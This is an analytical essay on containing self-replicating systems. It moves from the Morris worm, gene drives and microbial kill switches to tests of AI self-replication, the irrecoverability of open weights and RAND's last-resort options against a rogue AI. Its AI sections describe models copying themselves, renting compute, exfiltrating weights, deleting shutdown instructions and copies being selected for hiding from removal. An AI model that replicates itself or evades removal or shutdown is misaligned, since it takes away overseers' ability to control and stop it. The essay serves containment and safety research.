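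Shoch and Hupp found that cutting a network could also make a worm grow. If someone disconnected the middle of the cable, each half of a two-part worm lost contact with the other and replaced it, so reconnecting the cable left two worms on the network. The researchers later added a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits. After the early tests, their worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

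### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet to show how weak its security was. The Second Circuit's ruling upholding his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), describes how he tried to limit the worm.

Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each computer, because several would slow the computer down and expose the worm. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally did not install another if the computer answered yes. But Morris feared that other programmers would set their computers to answer yes falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

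Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. A computer that answered 700 times that it was already infected would get about 100 extra copies, and each of those would check other computers. Morris had also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out the copies, but the copies built up much faster than that.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found further faults in the check. Copies could fail to detect each other if they arrived within seconds of one another or if the computer was slow or busy. The limit therefore worked worst on overloaded machines, where it was most important. Even a copy that was going to quit collected its lists of targets and tried some passwords before quitting.

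When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, the friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. Many sites, including a major relay on the message's route, had reacted by shutting down their mail systems. According to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, the message took about 50 hours to reach one of MIT's main computers. By then administrators had removed the worm from most sites.

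Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, found no official count. Newspapers reported about 6,000, apparently because someone at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's computers and someone applied that share to the whole internet. But other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

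Morris could have built in a stop message like the one at PARC, but other programmers could have used it too. He had weakened his own limit to keep them from doing something similar. Anyone who releases a program into a network full of opponents has this problem, because the opponents can also use a simple recall method to defeat the program.

The worm nevertheless disappeared within days, because every copy relied on the same few security holes and thousands of administrators wanted to close them. Programmers at Berkeley published the first fixes in less than 12 hours. Spafford (1988) points out in *The Internet Worm Program* that the fixes would have spread faster if sites had not disconnected themselves from the network. Sites that disconnected were protected from the worm but could not receive the fixes.

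### Gene drives

An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. On average, an animal in a population of steady size has two surviving offspring and passes the gene to one of them, so the gene's multiplication factor is 1.

A gene drive increases the average number of copies a gene passes to the next generation. It contains instructions for cutting the matching chromosome at the drive's own position. The cell often repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. If 95 per cent of offspring then inherit the drive, instead of the usual 50 per cent, each copy in a stable population leaves an average of 1.9 copies instead of 1. The drive could spread even if its carriers had 40 per cent fewer offspring than other animals, because 1.9 × 0.6 is 1.14, which is still above 1.

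At a factor of 1.9, a drive that starts in one animal in a thousand makes up more than half of the gene pool after 11 generations. A very small release may therefore be enough to spread the drive. If the number of offspring varies at random, a single carrier's line dies out about 23 per cent of the time, but with five carriers, all the lines die out in fewer than one in a thousand releases.

This simple model leaves out resistance, which arises because a cell sometimes joins the cut ends together in a way that alters the site, so the drive can no longer cut there. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, included resistance in their models and found that it kept a drive from reaching every member of a large population. But even the least effective drives then reported were likely to be highly invasive, and small releases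 often spread to other populations that exchanged very few animals with the first. Resistance does slow a drive, but usually too late to keep it out of a neighbouring country that never agreed to the release.

New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warn that a self-propagating gene drive released there could spread by accident. The possums are a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a few animals carried there in a ship's hold could spread the drive to Australia's possums and harm the native population.

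Researchers have suggested releasing a second gene drive to remove the harmful part of the first. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, a 2019 assessment, objects that the second drive would itself remain in the gene pool, so the population would still differ from what it was before.

Building the limit into the drive is safer. In a split drive, the part that cuts chromosomes is elsewhere in the genome and is inherited normally, so it does not spread itself. A daisy drive is a chain in which each part drives the next but nothing drives the first, so the drive eventually stops spreading. Esvelt (2025) says in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation* that such a drive becomes ten or a hundred times more common near the release site and then fades.

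*Y-linked editors for invasive rodent control*, published in July 2026, compares several designs in a model of five mouse populations in a row, with one mouse a day moving between neighbours. The self-sustaining gene drives spread through all five. A Y-linked editor, which sits on the male chromosome and disrupts genes that females need, eliminated the target population and barely reached the others. Like any Y chromosome, it passes only from father to son, so it has no extra copying to help it spread.

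Some intermediate designs disable a gene the animal needs and carry a working replacement, so some offspring that do not inherit the drive die. Xu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, modelled three versions across connected populations. Two could usually spread after one sufficiently large release, though a narrow migration corridor could stop them. The third stayed within its release area and often retreated. Designers should therefore test a supposedly confined drive on a realistic map, since its spread may depend on the landscape.

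Self-limiting drives cost more to use. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* explains that older self-limiting methods require rearing huge numbers of mosquitoes and releasing them repeatedly, which is impractical across much of rural Africa. A self-sustaining drive is cheap because it spreads without further releases, but this also makes it hard to recall.

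All the evidence about what happens after a release comes from models and laboratory cages. Esvelt wrote in December 2025 that nobody had yet run a field trial. He considers the delay a moral catastrophe, given how many children malaria kills, but he wants trials to use localised drives rather than rely on the sea around an island for containment.

### Kill switches in engineered microbes

Biologists who engineer bacteria can add a genetic kill switch, such as a toxin gene that turns on when the cell leaves the place where it is supposed to live. But a mutation that breaks the toxin gene lets the cell survive, and many different mutations can break it.

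Mutants that have lost the switch can take over before anyone uses it. Most switches leak a little toxin, which slows the cell's growth. Suppose one cell in a million has lost the switch, and the ratio of its descendants to the other cells rises by 10 per cent every generation. They make up half the population after about 145 generations, or three days if the cells divide every half hour. The culture looks healthy throughout, although the switch would no longer work in half the cells.

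The US National Institutes of Health recommends that fewer than one engineered cell in 100 million should escape containment. *Rational Design of Evolutionarily Stable Microbial Kill Switches* (Stirling, Bitzan and colleagues, 2017) describes a switch that releases a toxin when the bacteria get cold, as they would on leaving an animal's body. The switch still worked after 140 generations in the laboratory. After ten days in the gut, fewer than one cell in 100,000 escaped, but this does not show that the switch meets the NIH limit, which is 1,000 times stricter.

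In *Recoded Organisms Engineered to Depend on Synthetic Amino Acids*, Rovner, Haimovich and colleagues (2015) altered three essential genes in bacteria so that the cells could live only if supplied with an amino acid that does not occur in nature. They tested about 100 billion cells and found none that could survive without it.

A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even very low rates can leave survivors.

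| Standard or design | Escape rate | Escapes from a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-triggered toxin | Below 1 in 100,000 | Up to 10 million |
| Recommended limit | Below 1 in 100 million | Up to 10,000 |
| Dependence on a synthetic amino acid | None found in about 100 billion | Probably fewer than 30 |

The third design works better because, to escape it, a cell has to gain a new ability. A cell with a toxin gene can escape through a mutation that disables the gene, whereas disabling an essential gene usually kills the cell.

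AI developers could copy this idea by encrypting a model's weights so that even a stolen copy would run only on chips that hold the right key. This protection fails if anyone gets the key or a decrypted copy. An instruction to shut down on request is more like the toxin gene, since a thief or the model itself might delete it.

### Tests of whether AI can copy itself

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets a fairly demanding test. Without help, an AI system has to plan and create a separate copy of itself that runs, accepts requests and can do everything the original can, including copying itself again. Of the 32 systems tested, 11 succeeded at least some of the time. One of the 11 used a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

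These systems already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. An escaped model would also have to find machines, get into them or pay for them, and avoid removal. *SOCK* (2025) tested whether copying persists and works in different computing environments. It found significant obstacles, because the models lost track of information during long tasks and made poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

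*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides AI self-replication into stages. The best models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these failures are poor evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got past some comparable obstacles, but their weights never left OpenAI, so no model copied itself. The most informative new test would have a model attempt all four stages in sequence inside a sealed network. A model that passed each stage 80 per cent of the time would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time, if the failures were independent.

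### Weights that anyone can download

A model can spread without copying itself if people copy it. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer can later take down the page or change the licence, but neither deletes the file from anybody's computer. There is also no security hole to close, as there was with the Morris worm, because the people who hold the copies want to keep them.

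Meta could not recall the weights of its first LLaMA model after they leaked in 2023. It had given them only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies and continued to share them.

Once a model's weights are released, users can remove its safety training. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a later Meta model for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the dangerous one.

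Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it, and a hospital that runs its own copy doesn't lose the service when the developer goes bankrupt. The developer no longer controls the copy, which makes these benefits possible but also prevents a recall. A developer can at least offer the model through its own computers for some months first, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

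Model weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, but they do nothing until somebody runs them. They are therefore a different problem from an agent that copies itself, though someone could use them to build one. Such an agent would not depend on a company that could close its account.

### RAND's options of last resort

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States could respond, quickly and alone, to a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world. He finds none of them reliable.

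One option for stopping an AI that has copied itself is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse could do more harm to the electricity grid that people need than to the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

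The second option is to shut down the internet. Officials could target the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep temporary copies of its records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

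Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete each copy, and coordinate that work without the internet. The sites that disconnected themselves in 1988 had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

Vermeer's third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would search for copies and delete them. He thinks this is more promising but highly speculative. Ideally the multiplying programs would have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. Much the same worry led Morris to weaken his limit.

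Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that requires long negotiation. His results therefore don't show that an AI on a few hundred known machines couldn't be stopped. They are a good reason to agree in advance who will shut down what. Officials would also have to identify the source. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise reported in October 2025 about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

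### Hardware, money and neglected computers

Powerful AI models are harder to spread than the Morris worm was because they need powerful hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, more than twelve 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours and is conspicuous, whereas a small worm could spread in seconds.

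What defenders can do depends on what is spreading.

| What spreads | What each copy needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A small program that uses a company's model over the internet | An ordinary computer and a working account | The company, by closing accounts |
| A small downloadable model | A good personal computer | The owner of each computer |
| A very large model | A dozen or more data-centre chips | Data centre operators |

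The largest models are probably the easiest to find. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, a model that needs thirteen of them costs about $940 a day to run, so a copy that cannot earn or steal that much soon loses its host. A model that fits on a home computer has millions of possible hosts but is less capable. This lower capability protects people only while small models remain too weak to spread by themselves, and small models keep improving.

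Defenders can also find most copies quickly and still fail to stop the spread. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. If defenders find every copy within two days, *R* is at most 0.2 and the spread soon ends. If they find only 90 per cent in two days and the rest sit for 200 days on computers nobody checks, the average copy lasts almost 22 days and *R* is about 2.2. Finding the first group in one day instead of two would lower *R* only to about 2.1. The defenders would do better to look for forgotten servers and abandoned cloud accounts.

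### Selection among copies

Removal might also favor copies that are harder to remove. Bacteria that lose a kill switch survive more often than the others and pass the loss on to their descendants, so they become more common. Copies of an AI model could also differ in ways that affect their survival and that they pass on. Copying computer files introduces almost no errors, so these differences would more likely come from further training or from the notes and instructions that agents pass to their copies.

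Searching for copies and deleting them could quickly select for those that hide. Suppose 1 per cent of copies carry instructions that help them hide, and 90 per cent of those survive each search, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The hiders make up about 8 per cent of the survivors after one search, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. This would happen even if no copy had a goal of surviving. The defenders would see the total number of copies fall sharply while those left became harder to find.

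Selection could also favour harmless copies. If defenders remove only the copies that cause trouble, those that do useful work and stay within their limits will last longest. The outcome depends on whether it is easier for a copy to behave well or to avoid notice. Defenders influence this by how they search. For example, a search that relies on copies' own reports favours copies that give false ones.

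No one has shown that selection of this kind is making AI agents harder to remove. Researchers could test it by letting agents copy themselves and change their instructions inside a sealed network. In one group they would remove copies that a monitor caught misbehaving, and in another they would remove the same number at random. After many rounds, they would move survivors from both groups to a fresh network and try to remove them.

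If copies from the monitored group were consistently harder to remove, and passed this trait on to their own copies, that would be strong evidence of selection. If the difference disappeared in the fresh network, that would suggest the survivors had just been on computers where the monitor worked badly. The researchers would also need a way to cut the power to the whole network, because a stop message like the one at PARC works only on copies that still respond to it.
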